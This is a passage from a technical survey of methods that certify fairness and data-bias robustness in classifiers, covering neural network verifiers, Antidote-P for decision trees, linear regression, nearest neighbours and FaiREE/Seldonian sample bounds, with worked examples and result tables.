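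FairQuant did not prove any measurable part of the Adult, Bank or German Credit input spaces unfair. The true fair share for that Adult network could therefore be anywhere from 19% to nearly 100%. A high certified share is good evidence of fairness under this definition, but a low one may only mean that the verifier stopped too early. The shares give every combination of features equal weight, as BoxQTE's shares do for tree ensembles. Kim and colleagues note that the method could use a realistic population instead.

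### Bounding the largest difference in output

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, bound how far apart the outputs for two similar people can be, instead of asking whether their decisions differ. A network f is ε-δ-individually fair if

|f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for every pair with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

Here ε sets how close two people must be to count as similar, and δ is the largest difference allowed between their outputs, which are usually probabilities. The condition is global because x′ and x″ can be any two possible people.

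In the one-neuron example, suppose d ignores s and measures only the difference in x. With ε = 0.1, the largest difference in output is 0.6, of which s contributes 0.5 and x contributes 0.1. With ε = 0, the difference is 0.5 at every value of x, even though s changes the decision for only a quarter of people. So δ measures the size of the worst effect but not how many people it harms. A small δ does not guarantee equal decisions either, because two similar people can have scores just above and just below the threshold.

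The advantage of this approach is that d can account for proxies. One metric in the paper is built from a model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. The metric ignores differences along the directions that best predict that attribute. A husband and a wife with otherwise similar records could then count as similar, which they do not under FairQuant's definition. But the metric also discounts legitimate grounds for a decision if they predict sex.

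To find the largest difference, Benussi and colleagues formulate a mixed-integer linear program, which maximizes a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each person. For each neuron, 0-or-1 variables indicate which straight piece of its activation function applies. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its encoding is exact. The final step, which turns a score into a probability, is a curve, so the program bounds it above and below with connected straight segments.

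These segments can make the answer too high but never too low, so the method is sound. As the solver runs, it tightens a lower and an upper bound on the answer. The user can stop it at any time and use the current upper bound as the certificate.

In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Proofs about one known person are easier because that person's features are fixed, so many neurons are certain to be either active or inactive for everyone nearby. When both people can be anyone, far fewer neurons have a known state, and every approximation has to hold across the whole input space. Most of the tests used networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons. Benussi and colleagues obtained bounds for networks with two layers of 2,048 neurons in three minutes, but the bounds became looser as the networks grew.

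They also used the solver during training. For each person in the training data, it searches for the similar person with the most different output, and the training penalizes that difference. On Adult, a 100-neuron network trained this way had a certified maximum difference of 0.0007, compared with 0.042 when trained with SenSR, an earlier method that gives no guarantee. Training it this way took nine hours. Even an eight-neuron network took two hours, compared with 21 seconds for ordinary training.

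The ordinary networks in these tests never saw the protected attribute. According to Benussi and colleagues, every one of them could still give two people only 0.25 apart outputs that differed by more than 0.5. That difference is enough to put the two people on different sides of the usual threshold.

### Averaging over realistic populations

Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, argue that global certification wastes effort on people who do not exist, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. They instead certify average individual fairness over populations that resemble the observed data.

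Write I(x) for the largest change in output between x and anyone within ε of x. Distributional individual fairness requires that

the average of I(x) over P is at most δ, for every population P within distance γ of the data.

(The paper swaps the letters ε and δ.) The distance between populations is a Wasserstein distance, of which the Earthmover distance is the simplest case. With the Earthmover distance and γ = 0.1, the certificate covers a Wasserstein ball, which is the set of all populations you can get by moving the people in the data by at most 0.1 on average.

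The calculation starts with a box that contains everyone similar to a given person. Plain interval arithmetic carries this box through the network, and the width of the resulting output range is an upper bound on I(x). This takes about as long as two ordinary predictions, so a lender could compute this local certificate for each applicant.

The method enlarges the boxes to cover other populations. The total enlargement depends on γ, and an optimizer divides it among the people in the data to maximize the average bound. The enlarged boxes include everywhere those people could have moved, so the result holds for the whole ball.

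The method is much faster than mixed-integer programming. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 neurons on a laptop in under an hour. They also trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on recent US census data. The table compares networks that simply leave out sex as an input with networks whose training penalizes the certified bound.

| Task | Accuracy: sex left out / fair training | Certified average difference: sex left out / fair training |
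|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.0% / 72.5% | 1.000 / 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% / 72.4% | 0.999 / 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% / 68.1% | 1.000 / 0.071 |

A bound of 1 is useless, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The certificate is therefore informative only for networks trained to satisfy it, and this training lowered accuracy by 4 to 9.5 percentage points. In another experiment, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on data from people in California and compared the bounds with results for other states. They set γ from the measured distances between the states' populations. The upper bounds were reasonably tight, especially for the networks trained for fairness.

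A bound on the average protects individuals much less than a global certificate does. The Income bound of 0.042 would still hold if the output swung from 0 to 1 between similar people for 4.2% of the population and did not change for anyone else. An applicant cannot tell from the certificate whether they are in that 4.2%.

The certificate also depends on a sample. Wicker and colleagues show that with a sample of at least ln(2/λ) / (2τ²) people, the sampling error is at most τ with probability 1 − λ. For their sample of 1,000, τ is about 0.043 at 95% confidence. This is slightly more than the Income bound, and adding the two gives about 0.085. Someone also has to choose γ without knowing how much future applicants will differ from past ones.

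Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that global methods could handle only a few dozen hidden neurons. FairQuant has since handled far more, but its similarity relation is much narrower and does not cover proxies.

### CertiFair: an early attempt at global fairness in training

Fairify and FairQuant can show that a network is unfair, but they do not make it fairer. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) combines a global verifier with a training method. Under its definition, two people are similar if each feature i differs by at most a tolerance δᵢ. Setting the tolerance to 0 for every unprotected feature gives the definition FairQuant uses.

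The method places two copies of the network side by side in a "product network", which outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. This turns a question about pairs of people into a question about one input, so an ordinary network verifier can check whether the output can ever be 1. The chosen verifier is sound and complete.

During training, CertiFair penalizes an upper bound on the largest difference in output between any two people. Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is globally fair if this bound reaches 0. However, the bound covers all pairs of people, including those who are not similar, so the theorem certifies only networks that give everyone the same output. For any useful network, the guarantee has to come from running the verifier after training.

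The experiments measured the share of category combinations for which the verifier found no unfair pair. When similar people could differ only in the protected attribute, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / CertiFair | Certified share: ordinary / CertiFair |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% / 82.3% | 1.8% / 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3% / 72.7% | 14.8% / 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% / 65.1% | 47.2% / 100% |
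| Law School | 87.6% / 84.9% | 34.2% / 70.1% |

These are large gains for a loss of about three points of accuracy. The networks also did not come close to giving everyone the same prediction. On Adult, for example, the share of positive predictions fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%. But the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each.

Khedr and Shoukry also compared local and global checks of the same Adult networks. When similar people could differ by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the local check around the training data certified 100%, but the global check certified 57%. Most of the unfairness was far from the training data, in the region that Wicker and colleagues consider less relevant.

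### Starting fair and staying fair

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents a method intended to make verification after training unnecessary. It starts from a provably fair network and is designed to make only changes that keep the network fair. As in FairQuant, two people count as similar if they differ only in protected attributes, and the intended guarantee covers every possible input.

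The first result is that a fair starting network always exists. If every weight is 0, the output is constant and cannot depend on the protected attribute. Such a network hardly learns, so Zhang and Sun used tiny random weights instead and checked the networks with Fairify. All six starting networks passed, each in between 2 and 38 minutes. They were easier to verify than trained networks, unsurprisingly, since the one for Adult was 75.4% accurate, the same as a constant classifier.

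The second result concerns the training steps. It uses derivatives, which measure how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. Suppose that a network is fair before a step. According to the theorem, it is still fair afterwards if each weight meets at least one of these conditions for every x:

1. The derivatives for the different values of the protected attribute add up to 0.
2. The derivative is the same for every value of the protected attribute.

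Under condition 2, changing the weight changes the output by the same amount for every group, so it creates no gap between them. Condition 1 is supposed to make the groups' effects on the weight cancel out, leaving the weight unchanged.

Zhang and Sun meet condition 1 through randomized response, a technique from survey research. During training, the program sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with another value chosen at random. If there are k possible values, it keeps the true one with probability e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1), where γ is a setting unrelated to the γ in the previous method. A further theorem concerns neurons that do not depend on the protected attribute even though at least one of their inputs does. If the average derivative for these neurons and all earlier ones is 0 for every x, the network is "expected to be individually fair" after the step.

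These proofs don't give a strict guarantee. The argument for condition 2 treats the network as linear near its current weights, which is only approximately true for steps of finite size. The problem with condition 1 is more serious. A training step multiplies each derivative by a term that depends on the person's prediction error, so derivatives that sum to 0 can still produce a nonzero step.

For example, a network with output w·s + v·x, where s is −1 or 1 and w starts at 0, is fair at first because s has no effect. The output's derivative with respect to w is s, whose two values add up to 0. Its derivative with respect to v is x, which is the same for both groups. Both weights therefore meet the theorem's conditions. But if people with s = 1 repaid their loans more often in the training data, ordinary training would raise w above 0, and the network would start to favour them.

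Randomized response fixes this on average. In this example it has to replace s half the time, which removes all the information s carries, and the average step for w is then 0. But each actual step uses a limited number of records, so w still moves a little. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large movement and show that this probability shrinks as the number of records grows. Even a small movement can change decisions near the threshold, though.

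Verifying the trained networks could have closed this gap, but Zhang and Sun checked only the people in the test sets. With their method, changing the protected attribute altered no decisions in any of nine experiments. With ordinary training, changing the recorded sex altered 74% of predictions on the Law School dataset. These results are strong evidence that the method works on typical people, but they do not certify fairness for anyone outside the test sets.

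Average accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.2%, and most of the loss came from COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on Adult took only 2% longer than usual, whereas LCIFR, a method that certifies fairness through a new representation of the data, took about four times as long. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters.

However, a network that never receives the protected attribute satisfies this definition automatically. Zhang and Sun did not compare randomized response with deleting the attribute, so their experiments do not show whether randomized response gives better accuracy. Neither approach prevents a network from using proxies for the attribute, which is why Benussi and colleagues could find large differences in output between similar people in networks that had never seen it.

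## Decision trees: proving that errors in the training data would not change a decision

A certificate for a finished tree or network does not cover mistakes in the data that produced it. If a manager unfairly rejected some past applicants, a classifier trained on those decisions may reject similar people today, and the company may have no way to tell which records to correct. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni address this problem in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. Their tool, Antidote-P, takes a description of the errors that the data may contain and tries to prove that correcting them would not change the decision about a particular person.

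*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduced the tool's predecessor, Antidote, to deal with attackers who add fake records to a training set. A tree sends each person down a single path, so Antidote only has to work out which paths that person might take, not every possible tree. For one image of a handwritten 7, it proved in 90 seconds that the label would stay the same if up to 192 of about 13,000 training images were fake. Checking this by brute force would mean training about 10⁴³² trees.

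### Describing what may be wrong with the data

A bias model B turns the training set T into a set of datasets, B(T). This set contains T itself and every corrected version that the user considers possible. A training algorithm L is pointwise robust on a person x if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every dataset T′ in B(T),

where L(T′) is the classifier that the algorithm produces from T′. Silva's proofs of individual fairness fix the tree and vary the person. Antidote-P's proofs fix the person and vary the tree.

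There are three basic bias models:

- Missing data: up to m records are absent, so B(T) contains every dataset that adds up to m records to T.
- Flipped labels: up to l people have the wrong label, so B(T) contains every dataset that changes up to l labels.
- Fake data: up to k records do not belong in T, so B(T) contains every dataset that leaves out up to k of them. This was Antidote's only model, and it also fits cases where a company collected too much data about one group.

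Users can limit a bias model to one group, for example by allowing wrong labels only for women with a negative job evaluation. They can also combine bias models, so that some women's evaluations may be wrong and some Black men's records may be missing. For combinations, Antidote-P adds records first, then flips labels, then removes records, because this order can produce every dataset that any other order can.

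These sets are usually far too large to check one dataset at a time. If up to 10 of 1,000 women may have the wrong label, there are more than 10²³ possible datasets. If records may be missing and a feature such as income can take any value, there are infinitely many.

### Training all the trees at once

Antidote-P therefore uses abstract interpretation to run the training algorithm on the whole set at once. This works because the algorithm chooses splits and labels by counting, so the analysis only has to track how far the counts could be off, not exactly which records are wrong.

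Suppose a branch holds n records and c of them have a certain label. With up to m missing records, the true share of that label lies in the interval

[c / (n + m), (c + m) / (n + m)].

The lower end assumes that all m missing people have a different label, and the upper end that they all have this one. With up to l flipped labels, the interval is

[(c − min(l, c)) / n, (c + min(l, n − c)) / n].

The minimum is there because nobody can flip more labels than the branch contains.

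In the paper's example, a company has nine past applicants with test scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. It accepted the four who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9, so the accepted share is 4/9. Adding one missing record could change that share to anything from 4/10 to 5/10, and correcting one wrong label could change it to anything from 3/9 to 5/9.

A tree with a single split divides these applicants at "score ≤ 3". The company rejected all four people in the lower branch. It accepted four of the five in the upper branch, a share of 0.8, so the tree accepts everyone who scores above 3.

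The rejected applicants who scored 1 and 8 are Black, and the bias model allows for one wrongful rejection of a Black applicant. If the applicant who scored 8 was wrongly rejected, the accepted share in the upper branch should have been 1, so the interval for that share is [0.8, 1]. A new applicant who scores 7 falls in this branch. The whole interval is above 0.5, so the tree accepts them whether or not the company made that mistake.

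That settles the label for this split, but different data might also have led to a different split. Antidote-P deals with this in five steps:

1. For each candidate split, it calculates the intervals for the label shares in both branches.
2. It turns them into an interval for each branch's impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, where p is a label's share. Impurity is 0 when everyone in the branch has the same label.
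3. It multiplies each branch's impurity by the number of people in the branch and adds the two results, which gives an interval for the cost of the split. If records may be missing or fake, the number of people is an interval too.
4. It finds the split whose cost has the smallest upper bound. Any split whose lower bound is above that figure can never be the best, so Antidote-P discards it and keeps all the others.
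5. For each remaining split, it follows the person into their branch and lists every label that could have the largest share there.

If the final list contains one label, the decision is certified. On the original nine records, the split "score ≤ 3" has a total Gini impurity of 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.32 = 1.6, the lowest of any split on the score.

Deeper trees are harder to certify because Antidote-P repeats the process inside each branch and has to assume that all the errors could be in that branch. If 0.1% of the records are wrong and a split divides the records in half, up to 0.2% of either half could be wrong.

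### Why a failed proof is inconclusive

Antidote-P is sound but incomplete. Its intervals can contain values that could never occur, so a list with two labels does not show that some allowed dataset would change the decision.

In the hiring example, the bias model allows only three datasets: the original, one that corrects the record of the person who scored 1, and one that corrects the record of the person who scored 8. All three lead to the split "score ≤ 3", so the decision about the new applicant is robust. Meyer and colleagues report that their method keeps only this split and certifies the decision.

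Their published formulas are too coarse to do that with nine records. The actual cost of "score ≤ 3" is 0, 1.6 or 3.1, depending on the dataset, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 4. The range for "score ≤ 7" starts at about 2.6, which is below 4, so that split stays on the list. The new applicant would fall in its lower branch, where either label could have the majority. The formulas therefore leave both labels possible, even though the decision could not change.

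### How many decisions Antidote-P certified

The main experiments used Adult, COMPAS and Drug Consumption, which relates people's personalities to their drug use. Meyer and colleagues added levels to the trees only while each new level improved accuracy by more than one percentage point. The table shows the share of test cases certified when up to a given share of the training labels may be wrong.

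| Dataset | Training records | Tree depth | Accuracy | 0.1% wrong | 0.2% wrong | 0.4% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 76% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| Adult | 32,561 | 2 | 83% | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | out of memory |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 64% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

The error rates are low. For example, 0.2% is about 65 people in Adult, nine in COMPAS and two or three in Drug Consumption. Historical discrimination could easily affect far more records.

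Antidote-P certifies more cases when records may be missing than when labels may be wrong. With up to 0.4% of records missing, it certified 94.5% of cases on Drug Consumption, 60.9% on Adult and 45.3% on COMPAS. Limiting the possible errors to one group also raises the certified share, because it leaves fewer datasets to consider. On Adult, with up to 0.4% of labels wrong, the share rose from 34.8% to 71.0% when only women with a negative label could be mislabeled.

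Meyer and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because some are easier to split cleanly. The best first split has a normalized cost of 0.30 on Adult, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.45 on COMPAS. When every tree has two levels and 0.2% of labels are wrong, the rates fall in the same order, from 70.2% for Adult to 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS. Split quality does not explain why Drug Consumption has the highest rates in the table, but its tree there has only one level, while Adult's has two.

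Antidote-P does not alter the training algorithm, so certification itself does not reduce accuracy. However, it works best on very simple trees. With 0.2% of labels wrong, adding a third level to the tree lowers the share of decisions it can certify on the Drug Consumption dataset to 4.5%.

The computing time and memory needed also grow quickly with the share of wrong labels. On Adult, checking one person took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% of labels wrong, but almost an hour and a half and 60 GB of memory with 0.6%. Adult is especially demanding because its features have 22,100 distinct values, each of which adds a possible split, whereas COMPAS has 53. Checks on the other datasets typically took less than a tenth of a second.

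### Unequal certification rates

When up to 0.4% of the COMPAS labels could be wrong, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and 38.8% of White men, but for no Black people. Meyer and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. The same split is best for every combination of race and sex, but it separates the labels more cleanly for White women (a score of 0.41, where lower is cleaner) than for Black people (0.46). They do not know whether this difference comes from how the data were collected or from a difference between the populations.

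The explanation is incomplete because Antidote-P calculates label shares from everyone in a branch, not just from people of the same race. In a tree with one split, two people can get different results only if one of the possible splits sends them to different branches. The gap must therefore also depend on how each group is spread across the branches, which the cost figures do not show.

The proofs may have failed because the intervals were too wide, so a rate of zero also does not mean that wrong labels would change the prediction for every Black person. The researchers took 100 people from the COMPAS test set and retrained the tree on 10,000 randomly altered datasets. With 3% of labels flipped, half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men received a different prediction from at least one of the retrained trees, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men.

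This supports their view that the disparity is real, but the groups were small and the error rate was more than seven times higher than in the original comparison. At 0.5%, the random search changed the prediction for four of the 100 people, and Antidote-P certified 9.3% of the full test set. That also leaves about 87% of cases that could be either robust or not.

The gap also depends on how the user describes the injustice. Under one targeted model, some Black people have a wrong record of reoffending because the police watched them more closely. At 0.4%, the certified share is around 50% for every group, but from 1.1% upwards it is 32.9% for White people and 0% for Black people. Under another model, some White people who reoffended escaped notice. This almost eliminates the gap, and Black men become the group with the highest certified share. Both models are plausible accounts of the same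 unequal policing, so a company could choose whichever makes its classifier look better.

### What the certificate leaves open

Pointwise robustness does not imply individual fairness. A tree could accept a man and reject a woman who is identical in every other respect, and both decisions could be certified, because each proof concerns only one person. As with Silva's proofs, a certified decision may also be wrong.

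The most serious weakness is that the user has to choose the bias model, and the proof covers only the errors that model allows. If a company rejected every woman who applied, but the user allows for only 0.2% of the labels to be wrong, a tree that rejects women would probably get certificates for those rejections, because changing so few labels would barely affect the data. Consistent discrimination can be easier to certify than occasional discrimination because it leaves the training data less mixed.

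### Linear regression: an exact answer

Trees are difficult to analyse because a small change in the data can produce a different split. Linear regression has no such jumps. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, exploit the fact that its prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ.

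The weights z depend on the features of the person and of the people in the training data, but not on the labels y. Wrong labels therefore leave the weights unchanged, which makes the worst possible errors easy to find. The algorithm calculates how far changing each label could move the prediction, then changes the labels with the largest effect, up to the permitted number.

For example, suppose two labels, 3 and 4, have weights −1 and 2. The prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. If one label may be off by up to 1, an error in the first moves the prediction by at most 1 and an error in the second by at most 2, so the prediction must lie between 3 and 7.

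For a yes-or-no decision, the algorithm checks whether this range crosses the threshold. If it does, the decision is not robust, because the range is exact, and the algorithm returns a set of labels that would change it. With up to 1% of labels wrong, 72.8% of COMPAS test cases were robust, compared with the 3.0% that Antidote-P could certify for trees. The classifiers differ, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from Antidote-P's looser method. On US census data from Wisconsin, 50.7% of predictions of whether someone earns over $50,000 were robust.

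A stronger penalty on large coefficients makes predictions more robust but less accurate. A faster version of the method calculates one range for each coefficient and reuses them for everyone. It checked 10,000 people in 22 seconds instead of 442, but like Antidote-P, it can fail to identify some predictions that are robust.

The exact method applies only to the standard least-squares formula and to errors in the labels. It does not cover models trained by gradient descent or adjusted to be fairer. Meyer and colleagues also warn of "fairwashing", in which someone presents a certificate as evidence that a prediction is trustworthy even though the bias model is poor or the task makes no sense.

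*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) applies the same calculation to a wider range of data, including mortgage applications. If up to 1% of the labels were wrong, the outcome could change for 38.7% of the mortgage applicants in the test set. In the census data, predictions for men were more robust than predictions for women in four of the five states studied, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

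Limiting the errors to a targeted group again made a large difference. When any 12% of the Wisconsin labels could be wrong, no prediction was robust. When only the low-income labels of Black people could be wrong, over 95% of predictions were robust, largely because the data included so few Black people. Targeted models call for caution because a group can be so small that correcting all its labels would hardly affect the overall result.

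The exact solution requires knowing how the company trains its model. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, do not assume this knowledge. They ask how many labels must change before some linear classifier can match all the altered labels and also give one person a chosen label. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so their tool calculates bounds instead. It gets a lower bound by dividing the data into parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the answers.

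For one image of a handwritten 0, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to allow the label 4. The lower bound is guaranteed only for classifiers that fit every altered label. Real training algorithms often tolerate some errors, so fewer changes might alter their predictions.

### Nearest neighbours: varying the person and the data

A nearest-neighbours classifier finds the K training records most similar to a person and gives that person the most common label among them. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) certifies these decisions against wrong labels and unequal treatment of similar people at the same time. This closes one of the gaps in Antidote-P's guarantee.

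Errors in the labels are the easy part to analyse. If 12 of a person's 15 nearest neighbours have the label "accept" and three have "reject", changing four of the "accept" labels to "reject" would still leave a majority of eight to seven. The decision is therefore robust to four label errors but not to five.

But similar people may have different neighbours. The method bounds the distance from each training record to everyone who counts as similar and keeps every record that could be among the K nearest for any of them. It then checks the least favourable choice of K records. Wrong labels can also change K, because the usual procedure tries several values and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The method bounds those errors and checks every value of K that could make the fewest.

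The table shows the certified shares for three of the six datasets. "Similar" in the last column means that numerical features may also differ by up to 1% of their range.

| Dataset and attribute | Wrong labels allowed | Wrong labels only | Plus a change in the attribute | Plus similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 10 of 10,500 | 95.0% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Adult, sex | 50 of 48,842 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 43.6% |
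| German Credit, sex | 10 of 1,000 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

Robustness to wrong training labels is not enough to establish fairness. On COMPAS, about a third of the people certified against wrong labels could no longer be certified when their recorded race was also allowed to change. The proofs took at most a few seconds per person.

As with Antidote-P, a failed proof is inconclusive. One dataset of student grades was small enough for Li and colleagues to check every possible version with one wrong label. They found that 70.8% of all decisions were robust, while their method had certified 60.0% of all decisions.

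The smallest groups had the highest certification rates. On COMPAS, the rate was 100% for White women, compared with 61.9% for White men, 60.0% for other women and 52.2% for other men. Li and colleagues suggest this is because, when a dataset contains few people like a given person, that person's nearest neighbours are far away, and small changes in the person's features rarely change which neighbours are nearest. A high rate may therefore reflect a lack of data about a group instead of better treatment. Some of the groups seem to have included only a few test cases.

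### Changing the training, and searching for counterexamples

Another approach, unlike Antidote-P, changes the training algorithm to make its predictions easier to certify. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) adds random noise to the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by voting. When an attacker could alter both the images and the labels in 2% of a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, more than 45% of test images were certified and correctly classified. Adding more noise masks the effect of more errors but makes each classifier less accurate.

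*Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) extends this type of guarantee to predicted numbers. Its certificate gives a range that holds if up to b training records are corrupt, because the exact prediction almost always shifts when the data change.

The methods that certify trees, linear regression and nearest neighbours still cannot certify neural networks, because neural network training is much more complicated. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) therefore looks for counterexamples instead of proofs. Its method ranks training labels by their likely influence on one person's prediction. It bases the ranking partly on a linear model that stands in for the network, and partly on how many neurons the person and each training record both activate. The method then flips the top-ranked labels, retrains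 the network and checks whether the prediction has changed.

On German Credit, the researchers tested every eligible label and found that the predictions for 38 of 182 people each depended on a single label. Their method found all 38, while random search with the same number of attempts found 17. Flipping at most 0.1% of the labels changed the prediction for 44 of 200 people on Adult and 27 of 200 on COMPAS. Each of these cases proves that one person's prediction is not robust, but the search cannot certify that anyone else's is.

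## FaiREE and Seldonian training: bounding group fairness from a held-out sample

A lender cannot check a classifier's decisions for everyone who will apply for a loan next year, because it has records for only a sample of that population. FairSquare assumes a model of the population. Methods that assume no such model measure the gap between groups on a held-out sample (records not used in training) and add a margin for sampling error.

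### How far the true gap can be from the observed one

Hoeffding's inequality provides a margin that is valid for any population. For n people drawn independently,

Pr(the observed rate is at least t away from the true rate) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 1,000 people from each of two groups and wants 95% confidence overall. It can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each group, which gives a margin of error of t = √(ln 80 / 2,000) ≈ 0.047. With 95% confidence, both observed approval rates are within 0.047 of their true values, so the true demographic parity gap may exceed the observed one by up to about 0.094. If the observed rates are 50% and 48%, the lender can certify only that the gap is at most 0.114.

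| People per group | Margin for each rate | Possible excess of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 22,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many people. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two rates reduces the excess for 1,000 people per group to 0.061, and an excess of 0.02 then requires about 9,200 people per group instead of 22,000. The usual normal approximation gives an excess of at most 0.044 for 1,000 people per group, but it is only approximately valid.

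Equal opportunity needs a larger sample because it compares only people with a good outcome. About a quarter of people in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000, so finding 1,000 high earners in each group would take roughly 4,000 people per group, and more in a group with a smaller share of high earners.

A fairness certificate should require evidence that the gap between groups is small. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a procedure that instead certifies a model as fair when a test fails to find a significant difference between groups, which is more likely when the sample is small. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so such a rule would certify the model, even though Hoeffding's inequality allows a true gap of almost 0.4.

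The margins above also require the lender to choose the classifier before looking at the held-out sample. If the lender tests 100 unfair classifiers on the same sample, and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass by luck. FaiREE and Seldonian algorithms solve this problem in different ways.

### FaiREE: choosing a threshold for each group

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, present a post-processing method for any trained classifier that gives people scores. The user sets a limit α on the gap and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. For equal opportunity, FaiREE then works in three steps:

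1. It takes the held-out people with a good outcome and sorts their scores within each group. Every score is a possible threshold for that group.
2. For each pair of thresholds, it calculates the probability that the true gap exceeds α, and keeps the pair if this is at most δ.
3. It estimates the error rate of each remaining pair and picks the most accurate.

The second step works because it needs only the ranks of the scores. Suppose the sample includes 1,000 people from a group who had a good outcome, and the threshold is the 300th-lowest of their scores. In the group's population, the share of good-outcome scores below that threshold is then close to 30%. If there are no ties, this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters 300 and 701, whatever the distribution of the scores. The group's true positive rate is therefore about 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

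The gap is the difference between two such quantities, so FaiREE can calculate the probability that the gap exceeds the limit α. With α = 0.05 and both thresholds at the 300th score, that probability is about 1.5%, which is below δ = 0.05, so the pair qualifies. If one group's threshold moves to the 320th score, the probability rises to about 7%, and FaiREE discards the pair.

The first theorem in the paper gives the minimum sample size. At least one pair qualifies if each group has

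n ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − α)

people with a good outcome. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is only 36 people. The formula comes from an extreme case in which both thresholds are at their group's highest score, so the classifier accepts almost nobody. The chance that a group's true positive rate nevertheless exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ, and the formula keeps the total for both groups below δ. A sample of 36 therefore guarantees that a fair classifier exists, but that classifier may be useless.

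This theorem covers each pair separately, but step 3 picks one pair after looking at the data. A second theorem accounts for that choice: if the list has M pairs and each meets the limit with probability at least 1 − c/M, then the chosen pair meets it with probability at least 1 − c. The list can be long, and a longer list raises the smallest limit FaiREE can guarantee. With both thresholds at the 300th score, that limit would be about 0.04 for that pair alone and about 0.09 with 10,000 pairs on the list.

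The second theorem also covers accuracy. If the original scores are close to the best possible ones, FaiREE's classifier is likely to be nearly as accurate as the best classifier that meets a slightly stricter fairness limit.

### What FaiREE achieved

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which calculates the best threshold for each group but has no finite-sample guarantee. They used 1,000 artificial records with irregular distributions and 500 random splits of the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the 95th percentile of the equal opportunity gap across runs, followed by the average accuracy.

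| Data | Limit α | FaiREE | FairBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.08 | 0.073 / 62.1% | 0.265 / 66.3% |
| Artificial | 0.12 | 0.115 / 65.7% | 0.297 / 65.6% |
| Artificial | 0.16 | 0.157 / 66.9% | 0.316 / 64.6% |
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.065 / 84.5% | 0.140 / 84.7% |
| Adult | 0.10 | 0.090 / 84.6% | 0.153 / 84.7% |
| Adult | 0.14 | 0.124 / 84.7% | 0.153 / 84.7% |

FaiREE met every limit, and on Adult it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The loss was much larger for equalized odds with a limit of 0.07 on both gaps, where accuracy on Adult fell to 51.2%. A classifier that predicted the negative class for everyone would get about 75%. With the limit relaxed to 0.10, accuracy recovered to 84.5%.

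FaiREE requires each applicant's group to make a decision, and it can give a man and a woman with the same score different decisions. This conflicts with individual fairness, as in the loan example, and anti-discrimination law may forbid it. Seldonian algorithms can avoid separate thresholds by using the protected attribute to train and test a model that does not take it as an input.

### Seldonian algorithms and the safety test

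Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named these algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function g that is positive when a model is unfair, such as the demographic parity gap minus 0.05. A training algorithm a is Seldonian if

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data. As in Jovanović and colleagues' certificate, the probability refers to the drawing of the data.

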